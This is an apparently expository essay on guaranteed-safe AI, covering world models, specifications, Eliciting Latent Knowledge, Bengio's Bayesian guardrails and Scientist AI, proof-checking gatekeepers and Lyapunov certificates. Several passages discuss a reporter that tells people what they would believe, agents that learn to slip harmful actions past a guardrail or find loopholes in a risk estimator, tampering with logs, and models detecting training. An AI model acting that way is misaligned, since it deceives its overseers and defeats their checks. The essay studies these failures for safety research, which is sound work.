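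Dalrymple and colleagues also don't want to simply train the whole specification. They have two doubts about reward models, which are networks trained on human judgements to score outcomes. First, these networks are not interpretable, so an auditor has no formula to read, not even the outer one that level 4 provides. Second, the data don't determine the reward. For example, people might rank three outcomes of a journey, from best to worst, as arriving on time, arriving late and hitting someone. The scores 10, 9.9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 10, 5 and 0. A route with a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time and a 5 per cent chance of hitting someone has an average score of 9.5 under both sets. A car using the first set would therefore choose to arrive late instead, while a car using the second would take the risk. More rankings of the same three outcomes can't distinguish the two sets.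 Questions about risks would, but other reward functions would still agree on all the questions and differ elsewhere.

### Getting a model that people can read

Level 3 is the attractive choice for the world model because a network can do much of the modeling without anyone having to trust it. The model then needs a format that a machine can write, a person can read and a verifier can reason about.

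Probabilistic programs, one candidate, are ordinary programs with random choices, so running one many times produces a distribution of outcomes. In *From Word Models to World Models* (2023), Wong, Grand and colleagues had a language model translate English sentences into such programs. For a story about a tug-of-war, the program gives each player a random strength, computes which team wins from those strengths, and updates its estimates as the story reports results. A separate inference procedure with known mathematical behaviour, not the language model, does the reasoning.

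For the braking car, a language model might produce something like this, with speed in metres per second and distance in metres:

```
road     = dry (80%), wet (19%) or icy (1%)
friction = 0.6 to 0.8 if dry, 0.3 to 0.6 if wet, 0.05 to 0.15 if icy
distance = speed² / (2 × 9.8 × friction)
```

Each line is a claim that a competent person can dispute. At 15 metres per second, the third line gives a stopping distance of 14 to 19 metres on a dry road and 77 to 230 metres on ice. If the language model had left out ice, a tyre engineer reading the first line could notice and add it. A neural simulator has no line listing road surfaces, so people would find the gap only by testing for it. However, experts might not notice a missing line in a program of a hundred thousand lines.

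Dalrymple builds the ARIA programme around this division of labour. Frontier AI models help to construct the mathematical models and the specifications, as well as the proofs. Teams of humans must audit the mathematical models because these have to serve as a "root of trust". Dalrymple wants to fix only the mathematical framework in which people and AI assistants develop models together, such as differential equations, and doesn't expect people to fix the vocabulary in advance. Here he follows the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who argued that the world is endlessly complex and that researchers should not build their own picture of it into AI systems. The models should also connect with each other, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model changes the demand in a model of the power grid.

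An engineer can inspect the assumptions of a learned world model written as a program, but still needs evidence that they are accurate. For example, the engineer can see that the program gives ice a probability of 1 per cent. Checking whether that is right for a mountain road in January requires weather records, and perhaps nobody has them.

### Accurate without being exact

One response is to give the model a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The engineer may not know the probability of ice, but she may be confident that it never exceeds 2 per cent on the roads where the car will drive. The model can then include the whole range from 0 to 2 per cent. This is called nondeterminism, where the model lists several possibilities without assigning probabilities to them. Dalrymple calls it Knightian uncertainty and wants models that combine it with ordinary probabilities, or Bayesian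 uncertainty.

Suppose the car fails to stop in time in 30 per cent of emergencies on ice and in 0.01 per cent of the others. If $p$ is the probability of ice, the probability of failure is

$$0.3\,p + 0.0001\,(1-p)$$

This grows with $p$, so the worst case in the range is $p = 0.02$, and the verifier reports a bound of about 0.61 per cent. Three situations are then possible:

- If the true probability of ice is 0.5 per cent, the car really fails in about 0.16 per cent of emergencies. The bound is almost four times too high, but it is true.
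- If the true probability is 5 per cent, the car fails in about 1.5 per cent of emergencies. The range was too narrow, the model was not a sound over-approximation, and the guarantee is false.
- If the engineer is unwilling to commit herself and allows any value from 0 to 1, the bound is 30 per cent. It can't be too low on account of the weather, but nobody would deploy the car on the strength of it.

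Nora Ammann, who helped write the original framework, relies on the first of these cases in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Critics had objected that a proof about a model is not a proof about the world, since every model simplifies. Andrew Dickson, whom she quotes, added that a proof about the world would need detailed and complete data about its initial state. Ammann agrees that no model is perfect, but answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that puts the temperature below 50 is accurate whether the temperature is 12 or 49. A model that predicts one precise future would need complete initial data, but a model that allows many starting points doesn't. In formal methods terms, the model has to be sound, meaning its claims must be true, but it need not be complete, meaning they need not imply everything that is true.

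The reply refutes the idea that any imperfection ruins a guarantee. It also makes the auditor's task easier, since vouching for "at most 2 per cent" takes less knowledge than vouching for "1 per cent". But "at most 2 per cent" is still a claim about the weather that someone has to vouch for, and the second case above shows what happens if it is wrong.

Ammann's example of a good abstraction is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in a simulation fitted to data. The soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, but a simplified version with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most human players. The example shows that a simple, readable model with learned parameters can work very well, but not that the model is sound, and Ammann notes that it has no certified bound on its error. She would add a monitor that detects when reality departs from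 the model and hands over to a backup controller. The robot can lose an occasional point because its springs are slightly off and still be a strong player, but a guarantee for a car has to hold in the rare cases where the model is wrong.

Over-approximation also becomes more restrictive the further ahead the verifier looks. If a model allows a pedestrian to move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, she could be anywhere within 2 metres after one second and within 10 metres after five. The second region may cover the whole road, and then the only policy the verifier can approve is to stop. Interval MDP abstraction, a common technique for such problems, divides a continuous range of positions and speeds into finitely many cells. For each cell and action, it computes lower and upper limits on the probability of moving to each other cell, and the verifier takes the worst case within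 these limits. In a discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, a defender of the technique points out that it can give sound bounds in finite time even for models with uncountably many states. The bounds may be too loose to justify using a policy, in which case the policy stays contained and the project fails harmlessly.

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one sceptic argues that harmless failure is the normal case. Suppose a system writes software, and the specification forbids code with hidden security holes. If the world model can't distinguish such code from safe code, a conservative verifier has to reject all code. The verifier is useful only if the model is good at predicting what the code does, which may take nearly as much intelligence as writing it. A defender replies that the model needs to predict only the variables in the specification, within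 the range of things the AI system may do. The sceptic doubts that this makes the task much easier, since almost anything in the world can influence those variables.

Both are right about some cases. The defender points out that engineers can prove a bridge's resistance to an earthquake without modelling the climate, and can prove a cryptographic protocol secure (under certain assumptions) without modelling the people who use it. The defender also hopes for a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a new chemical is harmful to swallow. Such a model would make AI systems for drug development much safer to use, but it doesn't exist yet. In each of these cases, somebody has found a boundary that few influences cross. Hidden security holes and most of what people do to each other have no obvious boundary of this sort.

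Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect trouble with level 3 when modelling human behaviour, because an accurate model of people may not be interpretable. A readable program can include a rule that drivers stop at red lights 99.9 per cent of the time, but it will have difficulty predicting a driver who has just seen a friend on the pavement. A large network trained on many hours of traffic might predict him quite well. The safe alternative is to assume that drivers might do anything physically possible, but then no car could ever cross a junction. So where an AI system deals with people, there is pressure to move down the scale, from a model that experts can audit to one that they can only test.

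### What a learned concept keeps track of

If the world model is a large network, the specification needs a way to refer to things inside it. The rule is about pedestrians, but the network's internal state is a long list of numbers. The natural way to connect the two is to train another network on examples that people have labelled. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes what can go wrong with this. The problem is how to get a trained model to report what it has represented about the world when people can't check the answer themselves.

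"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault that contains a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each sequence of actions. The owners choose actions after which the forecast shows the diamond in its place. But if a thief put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the forecast would still show the diamond in its place. The predictor may well represent the theft internally, because doing so helps it forecast other things. The owners therefore train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" They train it on cases where people have labelled the right answer.

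Christiano, Cotra and Xu compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state represents about the diamond. The human simulator works out what a person watching the cameras would believe and reports that. The two give identical answers whenever people judge correctly and differ only where people are deceived, which is where the owners need the reporter.

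More labels may not help, and mistaken labels make the problem worse. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a trick deceives them in 3. The human simulator agrees with all 1,000 labels and the direct translator with only 997, so training that rewards agreement with the labels favours the human simulator.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu proposed a series of remedies and counted each as a failure if they could describe a plausible case in which it broke down. One remedy is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that simulating a whole human observer is more complicated than translating. This fails if the predictor represents the world in terms so unlike human ones that translating is the more complicated task. A penalty on slow reporters has a similar problem. They say they know of no training method that reliably rules out the human simulator, though they don't claim that training would usually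 produce it.

The reporter is a neural predicate. In a level 4 specification, "the diamond is in the vault" would be a network trained on labels and applied to the state of the world model, inside a logical formula. If the reporter is a human simulator, a valid proof that the diamond stays in the vault with probability 0.9999 establishes only that, with that probability, a person would go on believing it is there. This is worse than the case in the previous section, where the stop-sign detector's errors come from glare and branches, which occur whether or not they deceive anyone. The vault's owners search for actions that score well on the reporter's answers, and that search can find the screen.

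The sceptic in the online discussion thinks most of the difficulty of guaranteed-safe AI lies here. If people had access to all the relevant variables inside a strong predictive model, they could define harm in terms of those variables, or judge most cases themselves. But getting that access is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and the sceptic thinks a formal framework around it adds little.

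The defender concedes part of this. If developers train a black box to predict raw sensor data and then try to extract the variables, they will probably have to solve the problem, and the defender isn't optimistic about that. But developers could instead train a black box to predict the variables in the definition of harm directly, so that nobody has to search for them inside it. Or humans and language models could write the world model, which may then be readable from the start.

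The first of these routes seems to solve only part of the problem. It settles what the model's output is supposed to mean, but the training data still have to state whether the diamond was there in each case. If those labels come from people who watched the cameras, the network again learns to predict what such people believe. The route would help to the extent that developers can get labels that don't depend on the cameras, for example by opening the vault and looking. They can do this for many ordinary cases, but they may not know what to look at when checking the outcome of a plan too complicated for people to follow.

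The second route is the level 3 model, against which the objection is much weaker. In a program that people can read, "diamond in vault" is a named variable, and the auditor can see which lines change it. There is no hidden knowledge to elicit, because the program contains only what its text describes. The drawback, raised in the sceptic's other argument, is that such a program may predict too poorly to be useful.

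Since 2021, researchers have tested parts of the problem on real language models. Burns and colleagues, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), use no human labels. They look for a direction in a model's internal activity that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as a measure of truth should. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023), showed that many things other than truth pass this test, including the opinion of a character in the text. When they inserted such an opinion, the method could pick it up instead of the model's own knowledge, which is the same fault the human simulator has.

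Mallen and colleagues got better results with labels in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, then trained simple probes on the models' internal activity in contexts without Bob. Their best probe recovered 89 per cent of the gap in performance between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those in its training data. So a model can hold the right answer internally while it outputs a wrong one, and a simple probe can often find the right one.

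For a neural predicate in a specification, this is encouraging but some way from sufficient. The researchers planted the errors themselves, on questions whose answers they knew, so they could tell when the probe was right. The owners of the vault can't check it that way against a trick that nobody has thought of. Also, nobody searched for inputs on which the probe would be wrong, which a developer does by adjusting a policy until it passes verification.

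## Trusting a learned estimator because it converges

People can trust a readable world model because they have read it, and a stop-sign detector because they have tested it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his collaborators propose another reason to trust a network, even if nobody can read it. They would train the network to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that the data and some starting assumptions determine exactly. If the network's error shrinks as data and computation grow, its parameters can remain opaque. Trust then rests on a theorem about the posterior, on the starting assumptions, and on a training objective that is minimized only at the posterior.

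### Weighing theories against data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply this idea to a guardrail, a program that checks each action an AI system proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. A theory, in their sense, is a complete candidate world model, which gives a probability to every possible observation. The system starts with a prior, a weight for each theory, and the weights add up to one. After each observation it multiplies every theory's weight by the probability that this theory gave to the observation, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to one again. The result is the posterior. For a theory $\tau$ and a set $D$ of independent observations,

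$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau) \prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, and the guardrail has to combine these into a decision.

Suppose a town has resurfaced a road, and three theories about how the surface behaves in frost start with equal weights. A car then makes ten gentle stops on frosty mornings without skidding, which changes the weights as follows.

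| Theory | Chance of a skid in a gentle stop | Chance of a crash if the car takes the bend at full speed | Weight after ten clean stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good grip | 1% | 0.01% | 69.1% |
| Reduced grip | 10% | 0.1% | 26.6% |
| Almost no grip | 25% | 20% | 4.3% |

The car's planner now proposes to take the bend at full speed in frost. The average crash risk, weighted by the last column, is about 0.9 per cent, so a guardrail that uses the average will allow the action if the town's limit is 1 per cent. But the road has only one of the three surfaces. If that surface has almost no grip, the crash risk is 20 per cent on every frosty morning.

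Bengio, Cohen and colleagues explain the alternative with a committee whose members each hold a different theory, one of which is true. A vote could go against the member who is right, but a guardrail that uses the highest prediction of harm can't underestimate the risk, because the right member's prediction is no higher. Since some of the theories fit the data very badly, the guardrail should use only the plausible ones. In the example, it would still count "almost no grip" as plausible and would block the action, because 20 per cent is far above the limit.

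### The bounds

The difficulty is to discard implausible theories without discarding the true one. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues prove their simplest result for independent observations from the same distribution. If the list of theories is countable, no two theories are the same distribution, and the true theory $\tau^*$ has a prior weight above zero, then the posterior weight of $\tau^*$ tends to 1. So after enough observations, it is safe to take the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability and use its harm probability, which will be at least as high as the true one. But the theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, so it can't be used to tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

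A car that chooses its actions according to what it has learned doesn't collect independent observations. The central result for this case, from Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, limits how far the weight of the true theory can fall. They show that the expected value of 1 divided by that weight never rises. The chance that this quantity ever reaches ten times its starting value is therefore at most one in ten, since otherwise its expected value, if it were frozen on reaching that level, would exceed its starting value. So with a probability of at least 90 per cent, the weight of the true theory never falls below a tenth of its starting value. In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it never falls below $\delta P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is its starting value.

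The guardrail can then keep a set $I^\alpha$ of plausible theories. A theory belongs to the set if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at all times and for every action,

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in I^\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid \tau)$$

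where each probability also takes into account the observations so far and the proposed action.

On the new road each theory starts with a weight of one third, so for $\delta = 0.1$ the town can set $\alpha$ to 0.03. The theory "almost no grip" has a weight of 4.3 per cent after ten clean stops and stays in the set, but after twelve its weight is 2.6 per cent and it drops out. Under the worst remaining theory the crash risk is 0.1 per cent, so the guardrail now allows the bend. If the surface really has almost no grip, the probability of twelve clean stops is about 3 per cent, and $\delta$ allows for unlucky cases like this.

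A weaker bound needs no such set. It is the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, divided by $\delta P(\tau^*)$. After ten clean stops this gives 26 per cent instead of 20. But if the true theory started with a weight of one in a million, the division would multiply the product by ten million, and the bound could easily exceed 1.

Both of these bounds depend on $P(\tau^*)$, the starting weight of the true theory, which nobody has identified. The town can use the smallest weight on its list, because the list has only three entries. An infinite list has no smallest weight, so somebody has to decide how small the true theory's starting weight can be for the guarantee to still cover it.

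### The exploding bandit

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers. Each lever has a list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and the game has a hidden list of the same form. A lever's mean reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each reward includes random noise with a variance of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends. The threshold is the best lever's mean reward, averaged over many games, so the levers with the highest mean rewards are also the most likely to cause an explosion. This represents situations where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety. A game lasts at most 25 turns, and the results are averages over 10,000 games.

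They compared four guardrails, each with several limits on the acceptable harm probability per turn:

- A guardrail that cheated by using the true theory had almost no deaths when the limit was low, but with a limit of 0.1 it died often. This is what one should expect, because a risk of 0.1 on each of 25 turns adds up to a 93 per cent chance of death.
- The weighted average also had no deaths at low limits. At higher limits it died frequently, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.
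- The rule based on $I^\alpha$ depended strongly on $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ near 0 it rejected almost every lever, so it had few deaths and little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1 it rejected few levers and died often. In between, it did about as well as the average.
- The rule for independent data was about as cautious as $I^\alpha$ with a low $\alpha$, although its assumptions were false in this game.

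The experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule beats the average. This is probably because the simulation drew the hidden list from the same uniform distribution that the agent used as its prior, which makes the average correct over many games. Nobody can arrange for the prior to match the true distribution in the real world. The case for the cautious rule therefore depends on the theorem.

The theorem also gave little protection at the settings where the rule was useful. Each theory started with a weight of 1 in 1,024, so a 90 per cent guarantee required an $\alpha$ below about 0.0001. At larger values, the harm estimate matched or exceeded the true probability far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for levers that weren't very dangerous. When the true probability was 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually led to an underestimate.

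The game also fixes three things that would be in doubt outside a simulation: the true theory is on the list, the list is short enough for a computer to go through, and harm is defined as a reward above a known number.

### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and others, proposes Scientist AI, a system that could estimate such probabilities for the real world. It is meant to explain and predict without having goals. According to Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero on 3 June 2025 to pursue this design.

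*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) is LawZero's most detailed account of its system so far. The core of the system is a network called the Predictor, which takes a statement in ordinary language and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. Training should push the Predictor towards the Bayesian posterior over causal models of the world.

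Software rewrites the training data before the Predictor trains on them. It marks each record either as an established fact, such as a measurement, a proof or the output of a computation, or as something somebody said. If a Flat Earth Society web page claims that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the software records only that the page made this claim in 2025. During training, the system must treat the claim's truth as a hidden variable and estimate it. In the diamond example, "the guard said the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there" become different statements, and the hope is that the Predictor learns to give them different probabilities.

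The training also never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to stay at home. The Predictor may learn to foresee this, but its developers must not favor a version because its forecasts lead to quieter roads. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues call this consequence invariance.

Finally, separate, auditable code handles any action, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much compared with staying silent. This guardrail uses the Predictor's own probability, which approximates the weighted average over theories. It doesn't use the 2024 rule of going by the worst plausible theory, so its threshold has to be conservative enough to make up for that. On the new road, the threshold would have to allow for a theory with a weight of 4.3 per cent.

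The paper is theoretical: it sets out requirements for the software that rewrites the data but gives no finished algorithm, and it leaves empirical tests to future work. LawZero has also published experiments which found that existing language models can recognise certain kinds of noise in their own internal activity. Developers use one of these kinds in training, so the researchers discuss whether a model could use it to tell that it is being trained. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero expects to use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale.

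### Whether the true theory is on the list

All the 2024 bounds assume that the true theory has a starting weight above zero. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a coin to show what can happen otherwise. The system considers only two theories, that the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 or with probability 0.3, and the coin is in fact fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 theory by 7/3, and each tail divides them by 7/3. When there have been ten more tails than heads, which is not unusual in 1,000 tosses, the system is 99.98 per cent certain of the 0.3 theory. Later it will be just as certain of the 0.7 theory, and it will keep switching between the two for ever. If heads means harm, then while the system is this certain of the 0.3 theory, a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.01$ considers only that theory and reports a risk of 30 per cent when the true risk is 50 per cent.

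With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the candidate theories closest to the truth, even if none of them is exactly true. This is limited reassurance, because closeness is measured by fit to all the observations. A theory that perfectly describes a million stops on dry roads but is wrong about ice may be the closest candidate.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer the worry by making the list enormous. Their theories are causal models that someone could write in natural language, mathematics or computer code of any length. Every known scientific model fits this description, so they consider it reasonable to require that a correct one is on the list. This is convincing, but the bounds also depend on the correct theory's starting weight. They suggest a prior that favours short descriptions. Such a prior typically halves a theory's weight for each additional binary digit, so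 a true theory that is 100 digits longer than a simple rival starts with about $10^{-30}$ of the rival's weight. To be sure of keeping it, the 2024 rule would need an even smaller $\alpha$, and the guardrail would then take into account a vast number of strange theories, some of which predict disaster for almost any action. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem. They also hope to find bounds that need only partial theories, so that no single theory has to describe the whole world correctly.

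The 2026 safety theorem avoids the issue by measuring danger with the posterior instead of the true probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards. The trusted base therefore includes the posterior, along with the prior and data used to compute it.

### Whether the network is near the posterior

Measuring how far a network is from the posterior requires knowing the posterior. A computer can calculate it for 1,024 theories but not for all the causal models that anyone could write down, which is why people train a network.

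Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore assume that the Predictor converges, meaning that the share of questions on which it is noticeably wrong tends to zero as training goes on. Their proof that confident errors become rare starts from this assumption and concerns the questions that typically come up in use. They accept that a Predictor with finite training may be overconfident on unusual questions. The 2024 paper already raised the problem of ensuring that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator, and such an agent would look for the questions on which the Predictor is overconfident.

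Bengio, Richardson and colleagues reply that, for important decisions, the system should leave a safety margin and abstain when it is uncertain. They add that it can check itself by breaking an answer into intermediate statements, with training that penalises inconsistent probabilities. This makes it harder for an error to stay hidden, but consistent probabilities can still be wrong, and the network may represent things it can't put into sentences. They acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge is only partly solved.

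Their main theorem is about Predictors that have not converged. It divides all possible Predictors into bands with nearly the same training loss, and it calls a Predictor dangerous if its use behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a chosen harm beyond a set limit. Then, at every step of training,

$$P(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

Here $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous at the start and training makes such Predictors a thousand times more common, the bound is one in a million. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release, describes the chance of ending up with a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated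 conditions.

The algebra is simple, so the argument depends on the two quantities. To argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues consider a chatbot that gradually damages the mental health of 100 users. The guardrail would have to misjudge, say, 100 messages to each user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given misjudgement, and the misjudgements are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. They present this as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the share is this small almost entirely because of the independence assumption. A Predictor that has failed to learn that flattery can be harmful would make most of the 10,000 errors for that one reason, and such Predictors might not be rare.

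Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because, with consequence invariance, training has no direct incentive to seek out dangerous Predictors. This is a good reason to expect less scheming than from a system that learns by pursuing rewards in the world, but it doesn't give a value for $C_{\text{bad}}$. They say that nobody can compute either quantity directly in practice, and that a search for dangerous Predictors could refute a claimed value but couldn't establish one. They also exclude honest mistakes due to a lack of data or computation, although a crash on black ice is just as harmful when it results from such a mistake. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger system that also needs independent verification and operational controls.

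### Who defines harm

In the 2024 bounds, harm is a variable that is either 0 or 1. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues don't require developers to define harm formally, but they do require data that carry information about it, and they leave the source of those data to future work. If people describe harm in ordinary language, the posterior can include several interpretations of the description, and a cautious guardrail would use the most worrying plausible one.

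However, as with the diamond and the camera, data can't always separate the interpretations. One theory may be that the variable is 1 when a crash happens, and another that it is 1 when the car's log records a crash. As long as the log works, both theories give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes, however much the car drives. If the log misses a crash, that observation favours the theory about the log.

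Bengio, Cohen and colleagues answer that, with a small enough $\alpha$, both theories are very likely to stay in the plausible set until the log first fails. If the theory about real crashes also counts tampering with the log as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But someone must have included tampering in what counts as harm, and the guardrail must foresee that an action amounts to tampering.

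The 2026 paper states the dependence on people more directly. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues leave it to the designers to specify the harmful event $H$, which they call a normative decision, and to choose the acceptable level of risk. Small risks add up over many actions, just as small errors in a world model add up over many steps, so the paper needs a further assumption, that the whole sequence of actions stays within the limit even if the guardrail uses the exact posterior. Someone has to check this assumption for each $H$ and each use of the system.

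The paper concedes that finding an $H$ which withstands optimisation pressure "would, on its own, arguably already solve the alignment problem". It argues that $H$ doesn't have to be perfect, because $H$ affects only the guardrail and the paper's analysis, and the Predictor's training doesn't reward it for avoiding $H$. This protects the Predictor from learning to exploit gaps in the definition. But if developers train an agent on which of its proposed actions get through the guardrail, the agent will learn to propose harmful actions that $H$ leaves out. The paper puts the safety of agents built around the Predictor outside its scope.

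## Keeping learned components outside the trusted base

The stop-sign detector, the neural predicates and Bengio's Predictor all belong to the trusted base, because a guarantee that relies on them can fail if they are wrong. The strictest view allows no learned component in it. Learning may find an algorithm, a controller or a proof, but a small program must check the result or a person must read it before anyone relies on it. The chain of trust would then end at a few hundred lines of checking code, and at specifications and models that people can judge.

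Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) set out the most ambitious version of this approach in *Provably safe systems*. They want engineers to plan for an adversary that hacks as well as the best human hackers and can persuade, bribe or blackmail people. Such an adversary could fake evidence that a system is safe but could not prove a false theorem.

### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro call a system provably compliant if it provably meets a formal specification. The system may be hardware, software, a social arrangement or a mixture. They propose four kinds of building block:

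- Proof-carrying code is software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy the specification.
- Provably compliant hardware includes a lock that opens only for the correct key, or a processor that refuses to run code without a proof.
- A provable contract is secure hardware that checks an action against formal rules before a device such as a drone or a DNA synthesiser carries it out.
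- A provable meta-contract governs who may change the other contracts, for example by a vote.

Dalrymple and colleagues describe how verified systems would form a hierarchy that goes down to physics. The bottom level consists of simple modules such as sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof from physical laws that it meets its specification. Larger systems combine these modules, and their proofs use the proofs of their parts. For an electronic lock, one proof would show that the software turns the motor only after it receives a valid key. That proof assumes the processor executes instructions correctly, which a proof about the chip would have to establish.

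The lower levels matter because attackers have already broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of their hardware. For example, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A proof about the software alone does not rule this out, because it assumes that memory keeps what the software stored.

Tegmark and Omohundro allow AI systems to discover the algorithm, write the code and find the proof. They keep people in control of the specification, with AI help, and don't let any AI system write the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of Python. An operating system can record which programs it has checked, so it has to check each proof only once.

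"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that only proof can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Since a computer has finitely many states, the paper concludes that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI system may find it. This is right about the mathematical description of a computer. However, the shortest proof may be far too long for anyone to find, so engineers who have failed to prove a system safe can't conclude that it is unsafe.

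### The gatekeeper

An opaque network could still propose actions while remaining outside the trusted base. A gatekeeper is a small verified program that sits between an AI system and whatever it could affect. The AI system submits an action together with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof, which takes much less computation than finding it, and blocks the action if the check fails. Bengio's guardrail instead compares an estimated probability of harm with a limit.

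Suppose an AI system flies a drone that must never cross a boundary, and it asks to fly straight towards the boundary at 10 metres per second for one second. The drone's engineers vouch that it starts braking within half a second and then slows by at least 4 metres per second every second. The drone would cover 10 metres during the requested second, up to 5 metres before the brakes act and up to 12.5 metres while braking, so at most 27.5 metres in total. If the boundary is 40 metres away, the AI system can prove the request is safe with a few lines of arithmetic. If it is 20 metres away, the AI system can't supply a proof, so the gatekeeper makes the drone brake.

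Braking is safe only because the gatekeeper approved the previous action on the condition that the drone could still stop in time. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about cars. Switching off a car's controller on a motorway is unsafe, so they want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

The network that proposed the flight is outside the trusted base, but the braking figure and the position sensor are inside it. If a strong tailwind halves the braking, the drone needs up to 40 metres to stop after an approved request, and the gatekeeper's proof no longer applies to the real drone.

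### Certificates that a network finds

Control engineers use a similar division of labour. They want to prove that a controller brings a system back to a target state, without following every path the system could take. A Lyapunov function makes this possible. It behaves like an energy that is lowest at the target and falls everywhere else. For a system with one variable $x$, which changes at the rate $f(x)$ and has its target at 0, a smooth function $V$ is a Lyapunov function on a region around 0 if

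$$V(0) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V'(x)\,f(x) < 0 \quad\text{for every other } x \text{ in the region.}$$

The product $V'(x)\,f(x)$ is the rate at which $V$ changes as the system moves. Finding a suitable $V$ is hard for complicated systems, so *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) uses a neural network to supply it. One program, the learner, trains the network to satisfy the conditions at sample points. Another, the falsifier, searches the whole region for a point where the conditions fail. Any such point goes into the training set, and the learner trains the network again.

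Take a car that is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, with negative numbers for the left side. Its steering reduces the distance at a rate of $x$ metres per second, so $f(x) = -x$, and the region extends 2 metres to each side. A real candidate for $V$ would be a network with many parameters, but here the learner can adjust only one number $c$ in the formula $V(x) = x^2 - cx^4$. Then

$$V'(x)\,f(x) = -2x^2\,(1 - 2cx^2)$$

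| Round | Training points | Learner's $c$ | Falsifier's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.3 | at $x = 1.5$, $V$ rises at a rate of about 1.6 |
| 2 | the same and 1.5 | 0.2 | at $x = 2$, $V$ rises at a rate of 4.8 |
| 3 | the same and 2 | 0.1 | no counterexample |

In the first round, the candidate satisfies the conditions at all four training points, so it would have passed a test on those points. In the third round, $2cx^2$ is at most 0.8 anywhere in the region, so $V$ decreases everywhere except at 0. $V$ is also positive everywhere except at 0, so it is a valid Lyapunov function.

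The first two candidates fail because $V$ rises and then falls before the edge of the region. *PolarNet* (2026) proposes a type of network that can't have these extra turning points, which rules out one common mistake before training starts.

Nobody can do the last check by hand for a real network, so Chang and colleagues give a constraint solver the negation of the conditions, leaving out a tiny area around the target where rounding would cause trouble. The solver sometimes returns a point that is not a true counterexample, but this is harmless because the point only becomes another training example. If the solver reports no violation, there is none outside the tiny area. Chang and colleagues applied the method to problems such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot, and they report much larger certified regions than the usual linear and polynomial methods give.

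A barrier function is the corresponding certificate that a system stays out of danger. It is zero or negative wherever the system may start and positive wherever the system would be unsafe, and it can't rise past zero along any path the system takes. For the car, $B(x) = V(x) - 1.74$ is a barrier function that reaches zero about 1.5 metres from the centre. A car that starts within that distance never drifts beyond it.

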